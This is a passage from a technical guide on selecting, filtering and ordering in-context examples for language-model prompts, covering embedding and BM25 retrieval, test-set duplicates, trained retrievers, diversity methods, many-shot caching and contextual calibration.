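The tester should embed the input without the answer, because the test item's answer is unknown, and should usually leave out the template's fixed words, which would make all the texts look more alike. But some inputs need their context. In a conversation with a booking system, "Make it Friday instead" could refer to a hotel or a restaurant. *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking* (2025) therefore embeds each user turn together with the dialogue before it. For questions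 about a passage, embedding the question alone tends to find questions of the same kind, while adding the passage tends to find passages on the same subject.

The best k varies by task and model. Liu and colleagues used three examples for sentiment because more brought no improvement, but their scores on Natural Questions kept rising from 5 examples to 64. In an initial test by Gnadt and colleagues, Gemma-4 26B did best with 8 examples, and the other three models were still improving at 32. Each additional neighbour is less similar to the test item than the one before, so a small pool runs out of close matches quickly. The closest neighbours may also repeat each other, as A and D nearly do in the worked example.

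A larger pool of examples makes a close match more likely. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pool for Natural Questions from 1,000 to 70,000 examples, scores rose with retrieved examples but barely changed with random ones. But a larger pool may also contain more duplicates of test items, so part of such a rise can be spurious.

### Word overlap as a rival

BM25, an older method from search engines, needs no encoder. It scores a pool case x by the words it shares with the test item q. In the form given by *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), the score is

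BM25(q, x) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, x)(k₁ + 1) / [f(t, x) + k₁(1 − b + b|x|/L)]

The sum runs over the words t in the test item. IDF(t) is large for words that few pool cases contain, f(t, x) is the number of times t occurs in x, |x| is the length of x, and L is the average length in the pool. The constant b sets how much the method penalises long texts, and k₁ limits the effect of repetition. For a text of average length with k₁ = 1.5, one occurrence of a word counts as 1, two count as 1.43, and further repetition never raises the count above 2.5. TF-IDF is a simpler, related method that turns a text's word counts into a vector, gives rare words more weight, and compares vectors by their cosine.

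Neither method can connect "The acting is never dull" with "A gripping performance", because they share no words. Embeddings can, which probably explains much of their advantage. In experiments by Kweon and colleagues, embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular general-purpose encoder, beat BM25 in 35 of 36 comparisons on the open models.

Embeddings do not always retrieve better than BM25. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the two for finding evidence in four Indian regulatory documents. Three of five encoders beat BM25 in 72 to 86 percent of set-ups, but MPNet-base lost to it in 72 percent, and BM25 was better on two of the four documents. The task was to find passages, which may differ from finding examples. Still, BM25 takes little enough compute to try in any comparison, especially if the inputs contain product codes, names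 or section numbers that have to match exactly.

### Telling the encoder what counts as similar

Two reviews can be similar in topic, sentiment or style, and an ordinary encoder mixes all of these into one similarity score. In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder, Instructor, that takes an instruction along with the text. It gives the same sentence one vector for an instruction to represent its sentiment and another for an instruction to find duplicates.

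Instructor learned this from pairs of texts in 330 datasets. For classification, the training moved similar texts closer together if they had the same label and further apart if they had different labels. With the right instruction, an encoder trained this way could separate "The acting is never dull" from "The acting gets dull". When Su, Shi and colleagues used it to retrieve examples for prompts, the average score over 11 datasets was 63.2, compared with 59.8 for the encoder they had started from. With a larger version, the average rose from 60.4 to 68.6. Only part of these gains came from the instruction, because the additional training data also contributed.

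Many recent embedding models accept instructions, but they may not follow them well. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tested eight models with about 50 instructions, some irrelevant to the task. Relevant instructions worked better on average, but irrelevant ones often came close. For one of the strongest models, a string of random letters was among the best instructions for matching science questions to their answers.

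Myntti and colleagues suspected that standard tests miss this weakness because every text in the pool is already the right kind. They therefore had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase each question and added the paraphrases to the pool. An encoder instructed to find the passage that answers a question should rank that passage above a paraphrase of the question. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the correct passage first for 72.4 percent of questions with the original pool, but for only 1.4 percent with the paraphrases added. Adding the same number of unrelated questions lowered the figure only to 68.5 percent, so the larger pool accounts for little of the drop.

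Further training with paraphrases as wrong answers raised the result on the difficult pool to 47.0 percent and lowered the original score by less than two points. When the task was to find translations, two of the eight models still reached about 95 percent with paraphrases in the pool, using their best instruction and language.

A tester retrieving examples usually wants other questions, not their answers, so an encoder's preference for similar questions is not a problem in itself. But an instruction such as "find reviews with the same sentiment" may have little effect. The tester can check by counting how often neighbours share a label with and without the instruction. Many models come with an instruction for matching a question to a document, and apply it only to the question. Examples and test items are the same kind of text, so it makes more sense to give both the same instruction, as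 Instructor does for tasks of this type.

### Duplicates of test items in the pool

If the pool contains a reworded copy of a test item, retrieval will very probably find it and put the answer in the prompt. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked by hand 1,000 test questions from each of the three question sets that Liu and colleagues later used. They found a training question with the same meaning and answer for 32.5 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6 percent in TriviaQA and 27.5 percent in WebQuestions.

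Lewis and colleagues also built a system that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 69.4 percent of test questions that had a duplicate in the training set, 7.0 percent of those where only the answer appeared there, and none where neither the question nor the answer did.

Duplicates could account for much of KATE's gain on Natural Questions. If all 13.0 points came from the 32.5 percent of questions with a duplicate, accuracy on those would have to rise by 40 points, for example from 29 to 69 percent. Repeating the neighbour's answer reaches that accuracy without GPT-3. Duplicates probably explain less than the full gain, since GPT-3 may well have been able to give many of these popular answers already. But one of the paper's own illustrations is a duplicate. The test question is which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati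 Bhavan are modelled on, and a retrieved example has nearly the same question, with a Persian style as the answer.

The results on ToTTo suggest that retrieval can help without such overlap. Retrieval raised BLEU by 16.6 points on test tables that shared many column headings with the pool, and by 7.3 points on tables that shared none.

Duplicates make a score misleading when the test is meant to measure how well a model handles new questions, but a company whose customers keep asking the same questions can legitimately keep old answers in its pool. When testing on new questions, the tester should find the highest similarity between each test item and any pool case, sort the results, and read the closest pairs. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) ran a similar check on 110 test questions and found no near-duplicates, defined as pairs with a similarity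 of 0.8 or higher. Myntti and colleagues removed every pair from their translation training data that had a similarity above 0.8 to any test sentence, measured by TF-IDF on four-character sequences.

The right threshold depends on the encoder, so 0.8 will not always work, because similarity scores from different encoders fall in different ranges. In the worked example, B has a cosine of 0.80 but is clearly not a duplicate. Filters based on words or characters also miss some paraphrases. Of 100 duplicate pairs that Lewis and colleagues examined, 81 differed by only a word or two, but the other 19 took more understanding to recognise.

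An early sign of leakage is that copying the nearest neighbour's answer scores surprisingly well. Another is that retrieval helps almost exclusively on the items with the closest matches. Reporting scores separately for items with and without a close match makes both signs visible.

### Misleading and one-sided labels

Min and colleagues found that random labels did little harm when the examples were chosen at random. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, repeated the comparison with GPT-J on three sets of reviews. Random labels again made little difference with random examples, but they lowered accuracy substantially when the examples were the nearest neighbours of the test item.

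Lyu and colleagues attribute this to copying. They measured it by putting the test item itself among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J repeated that label in 90.8 percent of cases when the label was right and 73.9 percent when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2 and 81.7 percent. Newer models may copy less than these old base models, and an identical input is the most extreme case. Even so, a pool for retrieval needs more careful labelling than a pool for random draws, because retrieval puts each mislabelled example in the prompts where it has the most influence.

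Correctly labelled examples can also cause problems if they all have the same label. About 13 percent of the tweets in the defamation data are criminally relevant. If the neighbours' labels were independent of the test item, about 33 percent of prompts with eight neighbours (0.87⁸) would contain no relevant tweet, so they would show only one of the two labels.

The usual remedy is to retrieve separately within each label, for instance the four nearest relevant tweets and the four nearest irrelevant ones. This can make the model flag too many tweets as relevant. With balanced examples, EuroLLM found 85 percent of the relevant tweets, but only 19 percent of the tweets it flagged were relevant. When the examples matched the label proportions in the data, it found 43 percent, and 45 percent of its flags were correct. The better choice depends on whether a missed tweet or a false alarm does more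 harm.

A tester can detect copying by selecting items whose neighbours mostly have a label that would be wrong for the item, then comparing the model's errors on them with and without examples. If the errors increase with examples and the wrong answers match the neighbours' label, the model is copying that label on items it would otherwise get right.

### Neighbours that share only the topic

For problems that require reasoning, the most similar text may be a poor example. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo two worked examples per question on seven reasoning datasets. The nearest neighbours tied with random examples on one dataset and did worse on the other six, though by only 0.1 points on one of them. On GSM8K, accuracy was 73.1 percent with nearest neighbours, 77.7 percent with random examples and 78.3 percent with no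 examples.

An encoder is likely to match two problems because both involve apples or trains, even if one requires division and the other subtraction. The model may then copy the wrong steps, much as reasoning models did with similar competition problems. The largest drop in this study, from 76.0 to 67.7 percent, came on the task of joining the last letters of several words. The rule is the same for any words, so choosing examples with similar words adds nothing useful.

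This failure is easy to miss because the retrieved examples look relevant. The sign is that they score no better than fresh random examples on the same items. The tester can then embed a short description of each pool case's solution method, if one is available, or use similarity only to make a shortlist. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) took the 20 nearest neighbours and had a second model judge how useful each would be for the test item. With eight examples chosen this way, the average accuracy of two small models on five classification tasks was 3.3 to 6.3 points higher than with the eight nearest neighbours.

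## Choosing examples by usefulness, variety or chance

Nearest-neighbour retrieval is based on the assumption that the examples closest to a test item are the most helpful. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection*, describe a case where this failed. A question from a set about everyday knowledge asked what John would find hardest to dust. Its four nearest neighbours were all about dust, and the last one asked where dust accumulates, with the answer "most buildings". That phrase was also an option in the question about John, and GPT-3.5 chose it. With four random examples about other subjects, the model correctly chose the attic.

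A tester can instead choose examples by measuring how much each one helps, by looking for ones that differ from each other, or at random. Random choice is more competitive with the other two methods than it sounds, especially when a prompt has room for hundreds of examples.

### Training a retriever on a model's own probabilities

The most direct way to measure an example's usefulness is to put it in the prompt and see how probable the correct answer becomes. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, score a candidate example d for an input x with the correct answer y as

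s(d) = P(y | d, x)

Nobody can compute this for a real test item, because y is unknown. Rubin and colleagues therefore computed it within the example pool, where every answer is known, and trained an encoder called EPR to predict which candidates would score well:

1. For each pool case, BM25 finds the 50 other cases with the most similar answers.
2. A language model computes s for each of the 50 separately.
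3. The five highest-scoring candidates count as good examples and the five lowest as bad ones.
4. Training adjusts one encoder for inputs and another for solved examples, so that an input's vector matches good examples better than bad ones.

The loss that training minimises is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, d⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, d⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, d⁻))) ]

Here d⁺ is a good example, each d⁻ is a bad example or one taken from another case, and sim is the inner product of two vectors. If the good example has a similarity of 2 and two d⁻ examples have similarities of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. Raising the good example's similarity to 3 lowers the loss to 0.17. Once trained, the encoders work like any others, so finding examples for a test item requires no calls to the language model.

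Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three tasks that involve turning sentences into formal representations. They used GPT-Neo, a base language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of correct outputs.

| Method | BREAK (questions split into steps) | MTOP (commands to an assistant) | SMCalFlow (calendar and similar requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Off-the-shelf embeddings | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
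| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Highest s, computed with the test item's answer | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice, but it shows how much useful information the encoder missed. EPR also worked with GPT-3, which was not used to train it, beating BM25 by 5 to 11 points. A small open model can therefore supply the scores when a commercial model's probabilities are unavailable.

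One test item was "Give the code of the airport with the least flights." EPR's first choice was "What is the code of the city with the most students?" The topic is different, but both solutions count something for each place, find the highest or lowest count and return that place's code. Another trained retriever, which learned from word overlap between answers, chose "What destination has the fewest number of flights?" This is closer in topic, but its solution never returns a code. GPT-Neo solved the item only with EPR's examples.

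Retrieval helps unusually much on these tasks because a model can often copy the structure of an example and change the names. On MTOP, 84.5 percent of outputs had the same structure as one of the examples. Of those, 71.6 percent were correct, compared with 23.4 percent of the outputs with a new structure.

Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of tasks with LLaMA-7B and eight examples. They added a teacher model, trained to rate each candidate example by processing it together with the input and the input's answer. They then trained their retriever, LLM-R, to reproduce the teacher's ratings using separate vectors for the input and the candidate.

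| Type of task | Random | Off-the-shelf embeddings | LLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? | 50.9 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 56.6 | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Summarisation | 38.9 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| Factual questions without a passage | 40.4 | 48.5 | 48.7 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 77.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 58.1 | 60.6 | 59.0 |
| Average over all 30 datasets | 57.9 | 62.1 | 66.5 |

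Most of the advantage over ordinary embeddings came from tasks with a few fixed labels. Wang and colleagues found that the retrieved examples often had the same label as the test item. The retriever had probably learned part of the task, so the labels of the examples it chose hinted at the answer, as with the sentiment-tuned encoder in KATE. It had also learned something more general, because it averaged 81.7 on four datasets left out of its training, compared with 75.3 for embeddings and 75.5 for random examples.

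Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model*, object that such retrievers learn a substitute for the real goal, a correct answer. They also found that most candidates do not help with most test items, which leaves few good examples to learn from. In their tests, EPR did worse than an off-the-shelf encoder on three datasets. Rubin's results support part of this objection. For 53.6 percent of the BREAK items, at least one of the 50 candidates led GPT-Neo to the correct answer when used as the only example. The candidate with the highest s did so for only 33.3 percent.

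GPT-Neo and LLaMA-7B are old base models, so a newer model that can do the task without examples will probably show smaller gains.

### Penalising repetition

EPR and LLM-R rate each example separately, so they can still fill a prompt with near-copies. Maximal marginal relevance, a method that Carbonell and Goldstein devised in 1998 for reordering search results, avoids this by choosing examples one at a time. Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, give each remaining candidate u the score

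α sim(x, u) − (1 − α) max sim(u, s)

The maximum runs over the examples s already in the prompt. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and at α = 1 the method is the same as nearest-neighbour retrieval.

In the earlier example with four film reviews, the test item was "The acting is never dull". Review A, "The acting gets dull", is the nearest and goes in first. With α = 0.5, the remaining scores are:

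| Review | Similarity to the test item | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. "Superb acting." | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C. "The soundtrack is dull." | 0.36 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| D. "Dull, dull, dull, even the acting." | 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.07 |

B and D are equally similar to the test item, but B is chosen because it repeats less of A. The prompt now has one negative and one positive review. If the tester wants a third example, C scores slightly higher than D, although its remark about the soundtrack has little to do with the test item. With α = 0.7, D would score 0.28 and C only 0.11, so a low α can lead to choosing an irrelevant example over a repetitive one.

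Kapuriya and colleagues tested the method on four classification tasks with three small models and two similarity measures. In 24 comparisons with plain similarity, variety raised the score in 15, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 2. If variety made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13 percent of the time. They tuned the number of examples separately for each method, so the largest relative gain, 9.7 percent, came from comparing ten varied examples with a single nearest neighbour. The method usually did best with α at 0.5 or more and at least seven examples, which makes sense because a short list has less room for repetition.

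Variety may matter more when examples include written-out reasoning. A problem that requires both addition and multiplication could benefit from one example of each. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, found that models could combine steps from different examples in this way. They also tested maximal marginal relevance, which picks examples that are similar to the question but different from each other. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, it beat random choice by 4.0 points on school mathematics, 3.9 on common-sense questions and 8.5 on judging whether one statement follows from another. The mathematics result is mostly of historical interest, since newer models rarely gain from worked solutions.

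Choosing greedily can miss a good combination, so *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) scores whole sets with a determinantal point process. This is a probability model that favours sets of dissimilar items. For two examples with relevance r₁ and r₂ and similarity s to each other, the score is proportional to

r₁² × r₂² × (1 − s²)

With cosine similarity as the measure of relevance, the pair of reviews A and B scores 0.38, and the pair A and D scores 0.07. Kweon and colleagues tested a version of this method, without its trained retriever, in their comparison of open models. It beat choosing the eight nearest neighbours in all 36 cases, by about 0.9 points on average.

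Choosing varied examples without regard to the test item is less promising. Wang and colleagues also tried grouping the pool into clusters and taking examples from different clusters, which averaged 57.0 on their 30 datasets, slightly below random choice. Qin, Zhang and colleagues concluded that similar examples work better for some tasks and varied examples for others, but their evidence is thin because they used 100 questions per task and the differences were between one and three questions.

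### Covering the topics a question needs

Two examples can have different wording and still teach the same thing. Kweon and colleagues therefore measure variety by topic. Their method, TopicK, first has GPT-4o pick out the main topics of each pool case. A small network learns to predict these topics from an embedding, so it can also estimate which topics a new question requires. The tester then runs the model under test on the pool without examples to see how well it handles each topic. The relevance of an example d to a test item x is

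r(x, d) = Σ required(x, t) × covered(d, t) / known(t)

The sum runs over all topics t. An example gets a high score if it covers topics that the question requires and the model handles poorly. After each choice, TopicK counts only the topics that the chosen examples have not yet covered. It also includes a term for ordinary similarity.

One test question asked for the name of organisms that mainly eat plants. The network gave these estimates:

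| Topic | Required | Known | Required / known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnivore | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Herbivore | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| Omnivore | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 |

TopicK chose examples about carnivores, herbivores and omnivores, in that order. It chose herbivores before omnivores, although omnivores were slightly more relevant, because Llama-3.2-1B had less prior knowledge of herbivores. The model's perplexity on the correct answer fell from 2.87 with no examples to 1.37 with all three, meaning that the answer became more probable.

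TopicK beat the eight nearest neighbours in all 36 comparisons on the open models, by 1.3 to 4.7 points and by 2.6 on average. With five examples, it beat nearest neighbours by 1.4 to 6.7 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. On the open models, though, it led the best competing method by just under a point on average.

Some of those competitors run the language model on 30 candidates for every test item. One of them took 37 times as long as TopicK to find examples for one dataset. However, TopicK requires more preparation because it needs topic labels and a zero-shot answer for every pool case. For a single small test, the gain may not justify that preparation.

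### Whether selection still pays with hundreds of examples

A model with a long context window can take so many examples that choosing among them may be unnecessary. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, using 64 examples per prompt on 18 datasets and three models, for 54 combinations. Choosing by similarity beat a fixed random set by a statistically significant margin in 5 combinations, and choosing for variety did so in 7. At their 95 percent threshold, chance alone would produce one to three such gains.

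Choosing examples by similarity helped when the prompt held only a few. To explain why the advantage faded with more examples, Baek and colleagues measured the region of embedding space that the examples enclosed. In almost all datasets, 64 examples enclosed more than 80 percent of the full dataset's volume. A random set of that size already contains most kinds of case, so a selection method can add less.

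In *Refract ICL*, Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite, that careful selection remains crucial even with thousands of examples. The table shows their scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro on a scale from 0 to 1. The retriever in the last column was trained on many tasks at once.

| Task | Random, 1 example | TF-IDF, 1 example | Random, 100 examples | TF-IDF, 100 examples | Trained retriever, 100 examples |
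|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating documentation into Japanese | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Spotting counterfactual statements | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Labelling the words of flight queries | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

With 100 examples, TF-IDF still beat random choice on all three tasks, but on two of them by much less than with one example. The trained retriever was best at translation but did worse than random choice on counterfactual statements. Simple word matching such as TF-IDF is therefore worth trying before training a retriever.

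Baek's team also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a difference in model cannot explain the disagreement. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of it. Documentation and flight queries contain many recurring phrases, and a close match can supply the exact translation or label. Baek's datasets include summaries and logic puzzles, where one example rarely contains part of the answer to another. Both studies also cover classification and translation. Baek's team found most of their significant gains on classification. On translation, similarity significantly beat random choice in only 1 of 18 combinations.

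The two teams also used different standards of evidence. Baek and colleagues counted only statistically significant gains, but they ran each translation and summarisation setting just three times, so they could have missed moderate gains on those tasks. Akula and colleagues reported score differences without margins of error, so a lead of 0.02 may be due to chance.

In tests by Akula and colleagues, raising the number of example flight queries from 10 to 30 cut Flan-PaLM 2's score from 0.60 to 0.15 when the examples were random, and from 0.83 to 0.16 when they were chosen by TF-IDF. Akula and colleagues also warn that adding examples without careful selection can be harmful, but careful selection did not prevent this drop, so the model's short window of 8,000 tokens is the more likely cause.

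### Choosing one large set for every test item

In long prompts, examples that change with every test item take a lot of computation because they cannot be cached. A tester can avoid this by choosing one good set of examples for the whole test.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, look for a small set of examples that would train a model in the same direction as the entire pool. They add a few trainable vectors to a small model's input and compute how training on each example in the pool would change those vectors. They then search for the set whose average change is closest to the pool's average.

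With 128 examples, this method beat random sets by 4.8 points on Llama3-70B and 4.9 on Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over nine datasets. On five commercial models the gain was 1.3 to 2.3 points. Over a third of the gain on Qwen2.5-72B came from one dataset, MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another. The chosen sets also matched the label proportions of the test data more closely than random sets did, and a tester could get part of the gain by balancing the labels.

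The advantage shrank as the set grew. On MNLI it fell from 15.7 points with 128 examples to 3.9 with 1,024, and it nearly disappeared on two tasks with open-ended answers. Finding a set in a pool of 50,000 cases took four to five hours, mostly on eight graphics processors.

An alternative that takes less computation is to draw several random sets of examples and keep the best. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this by testing five sets on a small model. The chosen set raised the two large open models' average scores by 1.6 and 1.4 points over random sets, but it brought no consistent gain on the commercial models, so a set that works well for one model may be no better than a random set for another.

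### Combining a fixed set with a few similar examples

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, get most of the benefit of retrieval while keeping most of the prompt fixed. In a prompt with 200 examples, 180 are chosen at random and reused for every test item, so the provider can cache them. The other 20 are the examples most similar to the test item.

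The saving follows from the way attention works. If c is the number of cached tokens, s the number in the similar examples and t the number in the test item, the attention computation for each new prompt is roughly proportional to

c(s + t) + (s + t)²

Suppose that each example and the test item have a length of 1. The hybrid prompt then takes 180 × 21 + 21² = 4,221 units of computation. Retrieving all 200 examples anew for each test item takes 201² = 40,401, almost ten times as much. With 50 examples in total, the hybrid prompt saves a little more than half of the computation by the same calculation. Golchin and colleagues report savings of about the same size.

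By their formula, the hybrid needs 21 times as much attention computation as a fully cached set of 200, which needs only 201 units. They describe the two amounts as similar because both grow linearly with the number of cached tokens. The tester's bill will also depend on what the provider charges for cached text.

Golchin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four datasets with 50 to 200 examples. The hybrid matched full retrieval where full retrieval did best, and beat it on two datasets. On one of those two, a tool-selection task, nearest neighbours alone did not improve on zero-shot prompting. Random examples did, and the hybrid did better still. A second version of the hybrid replaced the random examples with ones close to the centres of clusters of test inputs. Neither version was consistently better. If the test inputs are not available in advance, the tester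 can apply the second version step by step as they arrive.

### A case in which similarity did no better than chance

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, tested similarity against measured usefulness in simulated robot control. A model received camera images and an instruction, such as to put a wine bottle on a rack, and chose the robot's next movement. Its examples came from recordings of the same task, 20 for each task. At every step, the model's software retrieved the four most similar frames from whichever recordings were available.

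To measure usefulness, Li and colleagues drew 60 random sets of five recordings per task and ran the robot ten times with each. A regression then estimated how much each recording added to the success rate. They compared four ways of choosing five recordings in 760 new trials across 19 tasks:

| Recordings available to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the opening scene | 55.7% |
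| Random | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows shows that the choice of recordings mattered a great deal, but similarity to the scene barely predicted which sets would succeed. Within a task, the correlation between a set's similarity and its success rate was only 0.10. Similarity did help to identify the right task when the scenes differed. When Li and colleagues mixed recordings from two such tasks, all five nearest recordings came from the correct one. But when the two tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal, choosing by similarity was no better than chance.

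Nearest neighbours may also fail on some text problems because they match the problem's subject but not its solution. However, the earlier result does not carry over to text in general, since similar examples usually beat random ones in the experiments by Kweon and colleagues.

Measuring usefulness took 600 trial runs per task. Testing ten random sets directly took 100 runs in total and gave about two thirds of the gain. With sets of ten, choosing by usefulness also no longer beat choosing by similarity, because any two sets of ten from a pool of 20 are likely to share many recordings. Careful selection from a small pool therefore helps little unless the prompt can hold only a small part of the pool.

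### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model already does well without examples | Zero-shot, or one fixed set | No selection method can add much |
| Room for a few examples, and answers that reuse phrases or structures | BM25 or embeddings | A close match can supply part of the answer |
| The nearest neighbours nearly repeat each other | Maximal marginal relevance with α between 0.5 and 0.9 | It needs no training and little computation |
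| A large labelled pool, a stable task and many future queries | A trained retriever such as EPR | Heavy use can repay the cost of training |
| Questions that each draw on several areas of knowledge | TopicK | It covers topics that plain similarity misses |
| Room for hundreds of examples | A fixed random set with balanced labels, then the hybrid | Caching keeps the cost down |
| Similar cases with different solutions | Several random sets, compared on held-out items | Similarity may match the wrong feature |

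Any selection method should have to beat random examples on the same items. If the prompt is few-shot, the random examples should be drawn afresh for each item. For a large cached set, the fair comparison is the average of several fixed random sets. If a method has settings to tune, such as α or the number of examples, random choice should get the same tuning. Otherwise the method can appear better because it had more attempts.

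## Ordering the examples and placing them in the prompt

The tester has to choose the order of the examples and where to place them relative to the instruction and the test item. Four examples can appear in 24 orders, and eight in 40,320. Every order contains the same information, but in early experiments changing only the order could move a model's score from excellent to no better than guessing.

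### Four examples in 24 orders

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four film reviews from SST-2, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders led to more than 85 percent accuracy and others to about 50 percent, which is chance for two labels. With its best order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 exceeded 90 percent, about as accurate as models trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews.

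On film reviews, larger models' scores varied less with the order of the examples. But on a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, even models with billions of parameters varied widely. Adding examples raised the average score but didn't reliably reduce the variation between orders.

An order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another. One order scored 88.7 percent on the 1.5B GPT-2 and 51.6 percent on the 0.8B version. Between the 2.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the 24 scores was only 0.05. Lu and colleagues also compared label patterns, such as alternating labels or two of each in a row, and found none that did well across models. Testers therefore can't save money by finding the best order on a small model and using it on a larger one, and comparing two models with one fixed order may favour either of them by chance.

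### Choosing an order without labelled data

Most of the bad orders had the same symptom: the model gave nearly all test items the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose orders without any extra labelled cases:

1. For each of the 24 orders, let the model continue the prompt, so that it makes up a further case in the same format.
2. Pool the made-up inputs and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
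3. Use each order in turn to label the whole pool.
4. Compute the entropy of the predicted labels for each order.
5. Keep the four orders with the highest entropy.

If p(v) is the share of inputs that received label v, the score is

GlobalE = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If the pool contains 24 reviews, an order that leads the model to label 12 positive and 12 negative scores 0.69, and one that leads to a 22 to 2 split scores 0.29. A second measure, LocalE, averages the entropy of the model's probabilities for each single input, so it gives low scores to orders that make the model very confident about every input.

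GlobalE improved accuracy by 13 percent in relative terms across eleven classification tasks, and LocalE by 9.6 percent. Weaker models benefited most. GlobalE raised average accuracy from 61.8 to 69.4 percent on the 1.5B GPT-2, but only from 80.6 to 81.7 percent on the largest GPT-3.

GlobalE favours orders that produce an even split of labels. In the German defamation data, where relevant tweets are rare, it would favour orders that make the model flag too many tweets. It also needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't be used for open-ended answers. *Order Matters* (2024), a study of multimodal models, mentions a later method that avoids choosing an order by replacing a prompt of n examples with n parallel prompts of one example each.

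### Three biases in the model's answers

Zhao and colleagues found swings of the same size. Reversing the order of the two examples in a prompt lowered the accuracy of the 2.7B GPT-3 from 88.5 to 51.3 percent. They traced the instability of few-shot prompts to three biases.

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give answers that appear often in the prompt's examples. On a set of factual questions with four examples in the prompt, 50.2 percent of the model's answers repeated an answer from the examples, but a repeat would have been correct for only 24.7 percent of the questions.

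Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. When the examples were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90 percent of test reviews negative. On the factual questions, it repeated the answers from the first and second examples about 8 percentage points too often each, the third's 14 points too often, and the fourth's 16 points too often.

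Common token bias is a language model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its training text. On a test in which 14 topics appeared equally often, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Of the three biases, only recency can explain an effect of order by itself, because reordering changes neither the label words nor the number of examples with each label. Later papers sometimes reverse the finding. *Order Matters* (2025), for instance, attributes the swings Zhao's team measured to over-reliance on early examples. Recency is probably only part of the explanation. If it were the full explanation, orders with mixed labels near the end should have done well on every model, but Lu's team found no such pattern.

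### Correcting the bias with a content-free input

The biases mostly shift all of a model's probabilities in one direction. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 assigned high probabilities of "Positive" to many negative reviews, but even higher ones to positive reviews. Raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have produced 94 percent accuracy.

Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues propose, estimates the shift without labelled data. The tester replaces the test item with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and leaves the rest of the prompt as it is. An unbiased model should then find both labels equally likely. For each label v, the tester divides

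p(v | test item) / p(v | "N/A")

and chooses the label with the highest ratio. Suppose the model gives a review a probability of 0.7 for "Positive", but gives "N/A" 0.8:

| Label | Test item | "N/A" | Ratio | Ratio scaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.63 |

The answer changes to "Negative" because the model gave "Positive" a lower probability with the review than without one. With two labels, this adjustment is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.8.

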